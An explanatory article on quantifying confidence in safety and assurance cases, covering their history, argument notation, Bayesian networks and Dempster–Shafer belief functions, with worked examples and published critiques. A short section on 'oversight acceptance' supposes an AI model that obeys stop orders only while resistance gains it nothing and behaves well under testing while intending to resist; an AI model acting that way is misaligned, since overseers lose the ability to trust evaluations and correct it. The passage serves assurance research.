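# Methods for putting numbers on confidence in safety arguments, and how well they have worked

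## Safety arguments and what it means to be confident in one

A safety case is a written argument, backed by test results and other evidence, that the risk from using a system for a particular purpose and in a particular setting is acceptably low. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms, military equipment and cars. Since about 2024, AI companies and institutes have also adopted the idea for the most capable AI models. When the argument covers properties beyond safety, such as security or reliability, it is usually called an assurance case.

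A safety case cannot prove that a system is safe, because testers cannot run every input and analysts can overlook a hazard. Whoever decides to put the system into service therefore has to judge how far to believe the argument. Some researchers want to express that judgement as a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, calculated from the argument and its evidence. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, found twelve proposals for doing this, in a line of research that goes back to the 1990s. Engineers still disagree about whether the calculated numbers can be trusted at all.

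### Where the practice came from

Older safety law specified exactly what people had to do. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in England and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Parliament responded by requiring every seam to have at least two outlets. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, traces the slow move away from such rules. British nuclear engineers began writing safety cases for their designs in the late 1950s, after the Windscale reactor accident of 1957, and legislation made the practice compulsory in 1965.

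The broader change began in 1972 with the report of a government committee under Lord Robens. The committee argued that detailed rules encouraged people to comply without thinking, and took so long to make that they were often out of date by the time they were introduced. It wanted the people who create a risk to be responsible for controlling it, and regulators to set goals without prescribing methods. The Health and Safety at Work Act followed in 1974. In the same year, an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people. After a release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy, the European Community required operators of hazardous plants to produce a "safety report".

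Offshore oil was still under the older system on 6 July 1988, when an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first was that operators should have to submit a safety case for every installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). The HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, dates the start of the new regime to 31 May 1993. According to Rushby, reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade, but this before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of safety cases from that of other changes the industry made after Piper Alpha.

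These early safety cases were mostly long narratives. In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor design that relied on computers for emergency shutdown, and the engineers working on the safety case had no good way to fit computers into the narrative. They added an explicit argument connecting the evidence to the safety goals. But reviewers in the 1990s still had to annotate and cross-reference pages of prose to find the argument. This was tedious, so researchers turned towards diagrams.

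Standards or regulations now call for assurance cases in the car, rail signalling, nuclear, defence and oil and gas industries, and the US Food and Drug Administration asks infusion pump makers for them. In AI, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases, and that the UK AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024. They object that AI researchers tend to build the argument once the model exists, from tests in which nothing bad happened, whereas aircraft engineers base theirs on design decisions made throughout development, with testing as only one part of the argument.

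### An argument tree

Take an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein. The example is invented and absurdly small (a real industrial case can have around 500 entries), but it has all the parts:

- Top claim: the pump is safe enough for use on a hospital ward.
  - Subclaim 1: the pump never delivers more than the prescribed dose.
    - Evidence: dosing tests, and an analysis of the control software.
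  - Subclaim 2: the cut-off stops the flow before an air bubble reaches the patient.
    - Evidence: bench trials of the bubble detector and the valve.
  - Side-claim: overdose and air in the line are the only serious hazards.

The side-claim states the condition under which the two subclaims are enough. If the battery can catch fire, the side-claim is false, and even flawless evidence about doses and bubbles does not establish the top claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, keep side-claims separate from subclaims for this reason. They think most of the remaining doubt often lies in conditions like these.

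Most people who draw such trees use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. GSN users call claims "goals" and write them in rectangles. They put references to evidence in circles, and short descriptions of the reasoning between one level and the next in parallelograms. The main alternative, Claims-Argument-Evidence, uses different shapes and places more emphasis on the written justification for each step.

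In GSN, the side-claim about hazards would probably appear as an oval marked "A", for assumption. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) gives almost the same example, an assumption that the analysts have found all credible hazards. The standard defines an assumption as a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support. In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, by contrast, assessors or subject experts estimate how likely an assumption is to be true, and a side-claim can have its own supporting argument. The choice of notation can therefore determine whether anyone examines the weakest point in the case.

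According to the standard, drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. Readers have to decide for themselves whether the top claim has enough support, and Rushby notes that there is no generally accepted way to grade an argument that falls short of proof.

### Failure probability, confidence and argument strength

Suppose the pump's makers state subclaim 2 more precisely, as the claim that the cut-off fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A demand is any time air enters the line and the cut-off has to act. Suppose also that an assessor is 95% confident in the subclaim.

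"Less than once in 10,000 demands" describes the pump, and is true or false whether or not anyone has ever tested one. This failure rate, how often air gets into the line, and how badly a failure would hurt the patient together determine the risk. The 95% is how sure the assessor is of the claim, given the evidence they have seen. Another year of testing could raise that confidence without any change to the pump. A better valve could lower the true failure rate but leave the assessor less sure of the claim, because the old test results would no longer apply.

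Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, distinguish uncertainty in the world from uncertainty in the assessment, and argue that engineers had long neglected the latter. UK regulators in many fields ask for risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. A study group on computers in the nuclear industry, which included two of the three authors, recommended a companion principle that assessors should be as *confident* as reasonably practicable in the claim. No regulator had adopted it by 2007.

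The 95% is the confidence that the claim about the cut-off's failure rate is true, not the share of the time that the cut-off works. If the claim is false, the true failure rate might be slightly worse than claimed, such as one in 9,000, or much worse, such as one in ten. The confidence figure gives no information about which.

Bloomfield and colleagues described a safety-critical system to twelve experts and asked how likely it was to fail on demand. Safety standards sort such systems into bands called safety integrity levels, and level 2 runs from one failure in 1,000 demands to one in 100. Three experts doubted the system and gave very high failure rates. The other nine were about 90% confident that it belonged in level 2 or better. Yet the average failure probability implied by their beliefs was one in 100, the upper limit of level 2, because the small probability they gave to higher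 failure rates raised the average.

The strength of an argument is different from an assessor's confidence in it. Two assessors might both report 95% confidence, one relying on a single long bench test and the other on that test, an independent analysis of the valve and five years of hospital records. If the bench test turned out to have used the wrong tubing, the first assessor would have no sound evidence left, while the second would have little reason to change the figure. An assessor can also be very confident with almost no evidence, for example because the maker has a good reputation.

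A confidence figure could measure how likely a claim is to be true or how justified people are in believing it. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) ask which it should be in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, and they found no adequate answer in the literature. Their own approach leans towards justification, and counts the specific reasons for doubt, known as defeaters, that the evidence has ruled out. Other researchers treat confidence as an ordinary probability. Anyone who computes confidence from an argument assumes that the argument's strength can be measured or calculated. Graydon and Holloway observe that philosophers who study everyday argument do not generally treat strength this way, although these philosophers accept that some arguments are stronger than others.

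Engineers in industry use safety integrity levels to mean bands of failure probability, but Graydon, in *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic*, finds that they also use them to mean the confidence a system needs, the confidence its components need, and the confidence the evidence roughly supports.

### Numbers inside the claim and outside it

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two ways of using probability in a safety argument, which they call internal and external assessment. In internal assessment, the probability is part of the claim, as in "fails less than once in 10,000 demands". Engineers use reliability theory to get from test results to the claim, and the steps of the argument cite that theory. In external assessment, the claim has no number in it, as in "the cut-off works correctly", and the assessor assigns it a probability that expresses a degree of belief that it is true.

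The 95% in the pump example could be either. Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), gives the sample claim "95% confidence that the reliability is better than three nines", meaning that the system works more than 99.9% of the time. Here the 95% is part of the claim. Statisticians can derive such a figure from a run of tests, provided the tests resemble real use and the testers recorded failures properly. A reviewer still has to judge whether those conditions hold. For example, the bubbles in the bench tests may have been larger than those in hospital tubing. A reviewer who takes that possibility seriously and has no other evidence will usually be less than 95% sure of the failure rate.

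External figures are harder to determine because they have to cover doubts that no test statistic includes. Most proposals for calculating confidence in an argument try to produce external figures.

### Why some people want a number and others fear one

Evidence costs money, so a project must eventually stop collecting it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the stopping point as a threshold that balances cost against confidence, and say that people often set it informally, if they state it at all. A number for confidence would also help a project choose which evidence to collect. Assessors often ask for a second, independent line of argument when they distrust the first, but Bloomfield and colleagues found no guidance on how much confidence the second one adds.

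Estimates of confidence could also help match effort to risk. The 1993 guidelines for aircraft software, DO-178B, set 66 objectives for the most critical software and 28 for the second-lowest level. The lower number reflects a judgment that the other 38 could reasonably be dropped. With an estimate of confidence at each level, people could check that judgment. They could also compare one argument with another, or find the piece of evidence a conclusion depends on most.

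Expressing confidence in words can also mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, decision-makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, and the misunderstanding contributed to the invasion's failure. Bloomfield and Rushby cite this as a case for using numbers, and the *Challenger* disaster as a case against. Engineers had serious worries about the space shuttle's O-ring seals in cold weather, but managers relied on quantitative risk estimates that understated the uncertainty.

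Graydon and Holloway fear the same thing on a smaller scale, that people will believe a calculation because it looks rigorous. In their review for NASA, they found little evidence that any of the twelve methods would give trustworthy results when used by working engineers.

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. Thirteen had a negative opinion of quantitative methods. One imagined telling a regulator that the team was 86% confident the system would not hurt anyone, and then having to explain where the 86 came from. Others doubted that experts could put sensible numbers on individual pieces of evidence. More than half saw trouble in interpreting the result, such as deciding whether 0.82 is high enough or whether 0.87 would be.

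The interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks, and only two of the 19 had ever used a quantitative method on a real system. Neither was among the critics, and one was favourable, having found that experts give better judgements when they have a starting figure to react to. The thirteen objections are therefore reasons for not trying the methods, and give little evidence of how the methods perform. Fourteen interviewees had used confidence assessments, quantitative or not, to communicate with managers, customers and other stakeholders, and six had used them to support a decision to deploy. This matters because a bare number is most likely to mislead people who did not work on the case.

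A more modest hope is that the figures are good enough for comparing safety arguments. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) expresses doubt that anyone can yet produce a reliable absolute figure, but suggests that relative judgements are likely to be useful before a deployment decision. Comparisons can tolerate some errors that absolute figures can't, because an error that inflates both figures equally doesn't change the difference between them. They can still mislead if an error inflates only one figure.

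### Oversight acceptance

Engineers can count the demands on the pump and its failures, but some of the most important claims about AI concern a disposition. One example is *oversight acceptance*, which is an AI system's disposition to let authorised people monitor, correct and shut it down without working against them.

A developer could include a number in a claim that a model accepts oversight, for instance that it disobeys fewer than one in 10,000 orders to stop. But a model might pass that test without being disposed to accept oversight, if it obeyed only while it had nothing to gain by resisting. The more important claim is "this model accepts oversight in its intended use", which contains no number, so any probability for it has to be assigned separately.

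Three kinds of evidence might support it:

- Behavioural tests: researchers order the model to stop halfway through a task, or leave it an opportunity to switch off a monitor, and record what it does.
- The model's own reports: they ask it what it would do in such situations and why.
- Interpretability findings: they examine the computations inside the network for signs of what drives its behaviour.

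*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies behavioural results as empirical evidence and puts evidence that explains a model's behaviour in a separate mechanistic category.

The argument also needs a side-claim that the model behaves the same way under examination as it would in use. For the pump, the equivalent condition is that the tests use realistic bubbles and the right tubing. A model that meant to resist oversight would have a motive to make the side-claim false by behaving well in the tests and giving reassuring answers when asked.

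## Bayesian belief networks

A Bayesian belief network is a graph of uncertain variables that assessors use to calculate how much evidence should change their belief in a claim. It is most useful when the evidence may be unsound, for instance when a pump might have passed its bench tests only because somebody fitted the wrong tubing. Five of the twelve methods Graydon and Holloway reviewed use such networks.

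### Nodes, arrows and tables

Each node in the graph is a variable, such as whether the pump's cut-off works or whether it passed a bench trial. An arrow from "cut-off works" to "trial passed" means the chance of passing depends on whether the cut-off works. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. If "trial passed" has only that incoming arrow, the analyst assumes that earlier factors in the network, such as who made the valve, affect the result only through the cut-off.

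A node with no incoming arrows has a plain probability, which statisticians call a prior. Every other node has a conditional probability table, with one row for each combination of states of the nodes that point to it. Suppose an assessor starts out 90% sure that the cut-off works. A working cut-off passes the trial 95% of the time, and a faulty one passes 20% of the time. Bayes' theorem gives the confidence the assessor should have after a pass:

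P(works | passed) = P(passed | works) × P(works) ÷ P(passed)

The vertical bar means "given that". The probability that the cut-off works and passes the trial is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, and the probability that it is faulty and passes is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. The total probability of a pass is therefore 0.875, and confidence that the cut-off works after a pass is 0.855 ÷ 0.875, or 97.7%. After a failed trial it would be 36%. Larger networks work the same way, except that software adds up the probabilities of every combination that fits the evidence.

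### A worked example with a test oracle

Bloomfield and Rushby use a network to ask how much a successful test campaign shows about a piece of software. Their network has four nodes. Programmers build the *system* from a *specification*. Testers derive a *test oracle* from the same specification; the oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right, such as a list of expected answers. The *test result* depends on both the system and the oracle. The inputs are:

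- The specification is correct with probability 99%.
- The system is correct with probability 99% if the specification is correct, and 50% if it is not.
- The oracle is correct with probability 95% if the specification is correct, and 2% if it is not.
- A correct system always passes with a correct oracle, and passes half the time with a bad one.
- An incorrect system passes 5% of the time with a correct oracle, and 30% of the time with a bad one.

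The arithmetic is easiest to follow for a million imaginary projects:

| Specification | System | Oracle | Projects | Projects that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | correct | 931,095 | 931,095 |
| correct | correct | bad | 49,005 | 24,503 |
| correct | incorrect | correct | 9,405 | 470 |
| correct | incorrect | bad | 495 | 149 |
| incorrect | correct | correct | 100 | 100 |
| incorrect | correct | bad | 4,900 | 2,450 |
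| incorrect | incorrect | correct | 100 | 5 |
| incorrect | incorrect | bad | 4,900 | 1,470 |

Of the 14,900 projects with an incorrect system, 2,094 (14.1%) pass, compared with 97.3% of those with a correct system. Among projects that pass, 99.8% have a correct system, compared with 98.5% of all projects before testing. Among those that fail, 67.8% still have a correct system, because a bad oracle rejects half of the correct systems, so a failed test in this model usually indicates a problem with the oracle.

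Bloomfield and Rushby print different results, including 33.07% for an incorrect system passing. That figure must be wrong, because it should be an average of 5% and 30% and so cannot exceed 30%. The mistake does little harm in an example whose numbers they say they "plucked from the air", but in a real safety case, a reader who saw only the software's output would have trouble spotting a similar one.

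Most of the incorrect systems that pass are in the bottom row of the table, where a bad specification has led to both an incorrect system and a bad oracle. Bad oracles make up 5.9% of all oracles but 36% of those used on incorrect systems. An analyst who left out the shared specification and assumed a 5.9% chance of a bad oracle for every system would calculate the chance of an incorrect system passing as 6.5%, less than half the figure from the full network.

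The network can also help a team decide what to do next. Bloomfield and Rushby add a node for whether the specification is easy to test against, which is 95% likely if the specification is correct and 20% likely if it is not. If the specification is both correct and easy to test against, the oracle is 99% likely to be correct. If the team starts testing only once the specification is easy to test against, the chance of an incorrect system passing falls to 7.6%. A failed test then also lowers confidence that the system is correct further, to 35%. Bloomfield and Rushby think "what if" questions like this are more useful than the numbers themselves.

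### From an argument to a network

An argument tree for the same example has "the software is correct" at the top, supported by the claims that the specification is correct, that the software passed its tests and that the oracle is correct. No line joins the specification to the oracle, because neither claim is offered as a reason for the other. The tree links the tests to the software because passing them is a reason to believe that the software is correct, whereas the network's arrow runs from the software to the tests because correct software is more likely to pass.

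To build the network, an analyst therefore has to work out what could make two pieces of evidence go wrong together, and cannot just redraw the tree. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a creative act. They recommend simpler rules for most steps of an argument, and networks only where the subclaims depend on one another in complicated ways.

The tables are also hard to fill in. A claim with ten true-or-false subclaims needs a table of 1,024 rows, and no expert can supply that many sensible probabilities. Hobbs and Lloyd proposed in 2012 that engineers write the whole assurance argument as a network, and they use two standard formulas to reduce the work. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) describes the choices an analyst makes at each step.

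The analyst picks *noisy-AND* if the claim needs all its subclaims, and *noisy-OR* if any one of them can support it. Each subclaim gets a link weight, and one more number, the leakage, covers whatever the subclaims leave out, so a claim with ten subclaims needs eleven numbers. In noisy-AND, a link weight is how much belief in the claim falls if that subclaim alone is false, and the leakage is the chance that the claim is false even though every subclaim is true. In noisy-OR, a link weight is how much belief in the claim rises if that subclaim alone is true, and the leakage is the chance that the claim is true even though every subclaim is false.

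One of Hobbs and Lloyd's own examples concerns the safety manual for a software product. The claim is that information for application developers is available, and it rests on three subclaims:

| The manual defines | Confidence | Link weight |
|---|---|---|
| the development constraints | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| the product's scope | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| the system's safe state | 1.0 | 0.8 |

For each subclaim, the analyst multiplies the doubt by the weight and subtracts the result from one. With no leakage, confidence in the claim is the product of the three answers: (1 − 0.2 × 0.6) × (1 − 0.2 × 0.4) × (1 − 0 × 0.8) = 0.8096, or about 81%. A leakage of 5% would lower it to 77%.

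Graydon and Holloway reproduced the 81% but could not tell what it meant. With these weights, the claim can be 20% likely even if the manual does not define a safe state at all. They also did not know how true the claim had to be before development could go ahead.

*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) illustrates noisy-OR with a claim that has two independent supports, in which an assessor has confidence 0.5 and 0.75. With full weights and no leakage, the claim fails only if both supports fail, so confidence in it is 1 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.875. This is higher than the confidence in either support, and it is right only if the two supports don't share a weakness.

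Other researchers have tried to generate the network from the argument by a fixed procedure. Denney, Pai and Habli give the network roughly the same structure as the argument and grade each source of uncertainty on a five-point scale from very low to very high confidence. Confidence in a claim is a weighted average of the confidence in whatever supports it. Zhao and colleagues break the argument into single steps and use one standard network pattern for all of them. The pattern comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who analysed everyday arguments into premises, a conclusion, a general rule linking the two, and possible exceptions.

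The choice of formula affects the answer as much as the inputs do. Suppose a claim needs two independent subclaims, and an assessor is 90% sure of one and 50% sure of the other. Multiplying, as strict logic suggests, gives 45%. An equally weighted average gives 70%, and noisy-AND with weights of 0.6 gives 66%. Guiochet and colleagues criticize both Denney's group and Zhao's for not justifying how they calculated confidence in a claim from confidence in its subclaims.

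Averaging works poorly when one of the supports is essential to the claim. Denney's example concerns an unmanned aircraft that relies on a pitot probe, the tube that measures airspeed. Graydon and Holloway reconstructed the network by trial and error, then supposed that engineers had seen the probe fail more often than the claim allowed. The most likely grade for the top claim dropped only from high to medium, and "high" still had a probability of 34.5%. The probe has a quarter of the total weight in their reconstruction, so evidence that it is unreliable can't lower the average very far.

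### When two lines of argument share a weakness

Littlewood and Wright's *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (2007) uses a network to work out how much confidence a second line of argument, or "leg", adds to the first. This is the most careful use of a network in this literature, and Bloomfield and Rushby adapted their own example from it.

Littlewood and Wright consider a two-legged argument that a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. One leg is a long run of tests without a failure, and the other is a formal verification that the system meets its specification. The tests depend on the oracle, which judges whether each output is correct, and the verification depends on the specification. Littlewood and Wright assume the worst about both, so testers never see a failure if the oracle is bad, and any system passes verification if the specification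 is bad. They also allow for some chance that the system will never fail.

In their most encouraging case, the doubt is 12% with either leg of the argument alone and 4.5% with both. If the legs had nothing in common, one might multiply the two doubts and get 1.4%.

The inputs for this case are more favourable than they look. The oracle is correct 71% of the time when the specification is wrong, but only 38% of the time when the specification is right, so the two flaws are less likely to occur together. Littlewood and Wright describe the relationship as positive, but their published probabilities make it negative. If the relationship is reversed and everything else stays the same, the combined doubt is about 9%, not much better than with one leg alone.

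In another of their cases, the correctness of the specification and the correctness of the oracle are positively related, which they expect to be usual. Each is 80% likely to be correct, and there is a 10% chance that both are wrong. Verification alone leaves a doubt of 12%, testing alone 7.4%, and both together 6.2%, so an assessor who already has the tests gains very little from the verification.

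The shared weakness can have a much larger effect than this. In a version with perfect verification, 4,602 failure-free tests and a 20% chance of a wrong specification, the final doubt is 0.022% if a wrong specification always comes with a good oracle, and 9.8%, more than 400 times as high, if it always comes with a bad one.

When doubts about the specification and the oracle are very closely linked, a successful verification slightly lowers confidence in a system that has already passed its tests. Any system passes verification against a wrong specification, so a pass makes a wrong specification somewhat more likely. That in turn makes a bad oracle more likely, which weakens the evidence from the tests.

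Littlewood and Wright found a much larger drop in confidence when testing was the only evidence. An expert who begins with 99.6% confidence in the claim has 66.8% confidence after the system completes 17,921 tests without failure.

This counterintuitive result follows from the expert's initial beliefs. The expert thought that the system, if built from a correct specification, would fail about once in 2,500 demands. That rate is well within the claimed limit, but it implies about seven failures in 17,921 tests. If the specification and the oracle are both correct, the chance of seeing no failures is only about 0.7%. If the oracle is bad, seeing none is certain. The expert had initially given a bad oracle a probability of 0.6%, so the two explanations are now nearly equally likely, and the probability of a bad oracle rises to 47%. The expert also believed that if the oracle is bad, the specification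 usually is too, and that a bad specification usually means a very unreliable system.

Littlewood and Wright found these inputs by numerical search, and they take no position on whether real experts hold such beliefs. The search shows that the effect is possible, but not how common it is. The reasoning behind the effect is sensible, because an engineer who saw no failures where several were expected would want to check the test equipment. Fixed formulas like noisy-AND and noisy-OR can't produce this result, because under them favourable evidence never lowers confidence in the claim.

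### Two counterexamples from NASA

Graydon and Holloway looked for cases where a method gives an answer that no sensible assessor would accept. They kept as many of the original inputs as possible so that nobody could accuse them of misusing the method.

They took one from Zhao and colleagues' own example. The premise is that engineers have eliminated hazards A and B, with 90% confidence, and the conclusion is that the system is safe. A separate node represents whether the list of hazards is complete, which is the kind of condition that Bloomfield and Rushby would treat as a side-claim. Graydon and Holloway changed only the confidence in that node:

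| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% |
| 85% (original) | 89.460% |
| 0.1% | 86.404% |

An assessor who is almost certain that the engineers have missed a hazard should not be 86% sure that the system is safe. In the intended use described by Nešić (2021), the assessor can treat a claim as true if the calculated belief in it is above a threshold fixed in advance. With a threshold of 85%, the assessor would accept this system.

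The cause is a single conditional probability table. It sets the probability that the premises are adequate to 80% if the list is incomplete and someone could have obtained the missing information, and to 100% otherwise. An incomplete list can therefore reduce confidence by at most a fifth. All three results match a 20% chance that the missing information was obtainable, although the printed input is 85%. With 85%, the last row would be 74.7%, which is still far too high.

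The other counterexample concerns SERENE, a project whose manual supplies ready-made network patterns for safety engineers. In its pattern for safety, one node describes how often failures occur and another how severe they are, and both point to a node for safety. Graydon and Holloway invented two systems, Good and Bad, with four kinds of failure each. Risk is the sum of frequency times severity:

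| Good: frequency × severity | Risk | Bad: frequency × severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ × 10⁹ | 1 | 10⁻⁹ × 10¹ | 0.00000001 |
| 10⁻⁹ × 10⁵ | 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ × 10³ | 0.000001 |
| 10⁻⁷ × 10³ | 0.0001 | 10⁻⁷ × 10⁵ | 0.01 |
| 10⁻³ × 10¹ | 0.01 | 10⁻³ × 10⁹ | 1,000,000 |
| **Total** | **about 1.01** | **Total** | **about 1,000,000** |

The two systems, Good and Bad, have the same four frequencies and the same four severities, but Bad is about a million times riskier because its most frequent failure is also its worst. (The NASA report prints a total of 10 for Good, but its frequency and severity pairs add up to 1.01.) The SERENE pattern keeps frequency and severity in separate nodes and doesn't record which frequency belongs to which severity. It therefore calculates the same safety for both systems, so any rule that used this result to accept Good would also accept Bad.

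Graydon and Holloway concluded that a different formula for safety would not help, because the pairing is lost before anyone applies the formula. They suggest calculating the risk of each kind of failure first and then adding up the risks.

### Are generic patterns to blame?

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that Zhao's results are wrong but don't think they count against networks in general. They think the example shows the danger of a "one size fits all" pattern, and that analysts have to build each network for its particular argument. Their own method, Assurance 2.0, multiplies confidence in the subclaims by confidence in the side-claim. With 90% confidence in the subclaims about hazards, it gives 89.9% when the list of hazards is 99.9% likely to be complete, and 76.5% when it is 85% likely. If the list were only 0.1% likely to be complete, they would reject the argument as unsound before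 calculating anything.

These answers are much better, but they come from multiplication, not from a purpose-built network. Zhao's pattern would give the same figures if the table had a zero wherever the hazard list was incomplete. The arrows were adequate. The problem was one entry in a table that Zhao and colleagues had called "very arbitrary" and wanted experts to settle in practice. An analyst could put an equally poor number into a network built from scratch.

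Multiplication also changes what the answer means. Multiplying through with the 0.1% figure gives 0.09%, which can't sensibly be the probability that the system is safe, because a system with an incomplete hazard list may still be harmless. The product is better read as the least confidence that the argument supports. An assessor who reads it as a forecast will greatly underestimate the chance that the system is safe.

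The diagnosis fits SERENE better. Its pattern has no arrow between frequency and severity, although the two are related in any real system, and an analyst thinking about a particular machine might well notice the omission. But Bloomfield and Rushby don't address this counterexample specifically. They set SERENE aside because its networks replace the safety argument instead of starting from one.

Graydon and Holloway grant that these cases may be rare exceptions and that the methods may usually do well, but they want to see studies of typical analysts assessing typical arguments. Such studies are more important when analysts build every network by hand, because the result then depends on how well each analyst spots the dependencies.

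Between 2010 and 2016, engineers at BlackBerry QNX prepared six assurance cases for the company's operating system for safety-critical equipment. Each case had an argument in Goal Structuring Notation for the auditors and a Bayesian network to convince the company's own safety engineers. Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, valued the network because it could express doubt and give some evidence more weight than the rest. He also warned that rough inputs such as "about 60%" can produce an output like 78.73662772635%, whose precision can mislead.

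All six cases satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, the company dropped the network and asked its engineers to list reasons why the system might be unsafe. They found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed. For example, programmers had always said yes when asked whether they published the results of an automatic code check. When they were asked for exceptions instead, some recalled that colleagues did not always repeat the check after revising their code. Hobbs does not report a controlled comparison, and reviewing an old product afresh might have revealed some of these problems anyway. But no calculation on the earlier networks could have accounted for a lapse that nobody had mentioned to their builders.

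## Dempster–Shafer belief functions and the opinion triangle

A Bayesian network needs a probability for every variable, even one that nobody has studied, and a single probability cannot distinguish mixed evidence from no evidence. Suppose an assessor is judging two valves for the infusion pump. The first has many test reports, half favourable and half unfavourable, while the second is a new design that nobody has tested. The assessor might give each a 50% chance of being safe, but engineers should investigate the first valve's failures and start testing the second.

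Dempster–Shafer theory lets an assessor leave part of a belief uncommitted. Arthur Dempster introduced the idea in the 1960s to put upper and lower bounds on probabilities, and Glenn Shafer extended it in a 1976 book. Six of the twelve methods in Graydon and Holloway's review use the theory or a close relative.

### Mass, belief and plausibility

The assessor lists the possible answers, exactly one of which is true, and divides a total *mass* of 1 among them. The assessor can also assign mass to a set of answers, which represents the degree of belief that one of them is true when the assessor can't tell which.

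Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, give the example of a system failure that any of three components could have caused. An expert on component A assigns a probability of 0.3 to A being the cause and knows nothing about B or C. A traditional analysis might split the remaining 0.7 equally, giving B and C 0.35 each, which is more precise than the expert's knowledge justifies. In Dempster–Shafer theory, the expert can assign 0.7 to "B or C" without dividing it between them.

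*Belief* in an answer is the mass on that answer alone. For a set of answers, it is the total mass on the set and its subsets. *Plausibility* is one minus the belief that the answer is false. Here the belief in B is 0 because no mass is on B alone, and its plausibility is 0.7 because 0.7 of the mass is compatible with B.

A safety claim is either true or false, so an opinion about it needs three masses, for safe, unsafe and uncommitted. The valve with mixed reports might get (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the untested one (0, 0, 1). An opinion of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) gives "safe" a belief of 0.8 and a plausibility of 0.9.

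### Dempster's rule

Suppose one source of evidence gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and an independent source gives (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). Dempster's rule combines them by multiplying every mass in one opinion by every mass in the other:

| | Safe 0.7 | Unsafe 0.1 | Uncommitted 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe 0.8** | safe 0.56 | conflict 0.08 | safe 0.16 |
| **Unsafe 0.1** | conflict 0.07 | unsafe 0.01 | unsafe 0.02 |
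| **Uncommitted 0.1** | safe 0.07 | unsafe 0.01 | uncommitted 0.02 |

Each product goes to whatever the two masses have in common. "Safe" and "uncommitted" have "safe" in common, while "safe" and "unsafe" have nothing in common and so conflict. The conflict, K, is 0.08 + 0.07 = 0.15. The rule discards it and divides the other totals by 1 − K so that they add up to 1 again:

m(C) = [sum of m₁(A) × m₂(B) over all pairs whose overlap is C] ÷ (1 − K)

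Safe gets 0.79 ÷ 0.85 = 0.929, unsafe 0.04 ÷ 0.85 = 0.047, and uncommitted 0.02 ÷ 0.85 = 0.024.

Both sources assign 0.1 to "unsafe", but the combined figure is less than half that. This is reasonable if the sources are independent witnesses to a yes-or-no fact, since two witnesses who favour the same answer are more convincing than one, but it is wrong if they share their evidence. For example, combining the opinion (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) with an exact copy of itself raises belief in "safe" from 0.7 to 0.895, although the copy adds no evidence.

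### Zadeh's two doctors

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh objected to discarding the conflict. *Zadeh Example*, a guide to a statistical software package, repeats his example of two doctors who examine the same patient. One gives meningitis a probability of 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The other gives concussion 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. They share only the tumour diagnosis, and the product of its two probabilities is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The other 0.9999 is conflict. The rule divides 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999, which gives 1, so the tumour becomes certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

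This happens because each doctor gives the other's main diagnosis a probability of exactly zero. Multiplying the two sets of ordinary probabilities and rescaling them gives the same result. If the assessor treats each doctor as 99% reliable and leaves the last 1% of mass uncommitted, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion about 49% each and the tumour 1.5%. One defence of the rule is therefore that the inputs were wrong, because no real doctor should be so sure. But an assessor who carelessly enters a zero gets no warning unless the software also reports K.

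Other defenders model the problem differently. The software guide sets it up as a small network of beliefs, and *Zadeh Example* reports that Dempster's rule gives a realistic result there. Zadeh (1986) conjectured in *A simple view of the Dempster-Shafer theory of evidence* that some evidence cannot be combined. Yen replied in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* that the conjecture depends on how Zadeh represents masses and does not affect Dempster's rule under another representation. Among the critics, Dezert, Tchamova and Han built an electronic circuit to combine the two opinions physically, and its output disagreed with Dempster's rule. The circuit shows that signals can combine in another way, but it does not show how a doctor ought to reason.

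Researchers have also proposed many other rules, several of which Sentz and Ferson survey. They differ mainly in what happens to the conflict:

| Rule | Treatment of conflict | Result for the two doctors | Belief in "safe" in the earlier example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | discard it and rescale | tumour 1 | 0.929 |
| Yager | make it uncommitted | tumour 0.0001, uncommitted 0.9999 | 0.79 |
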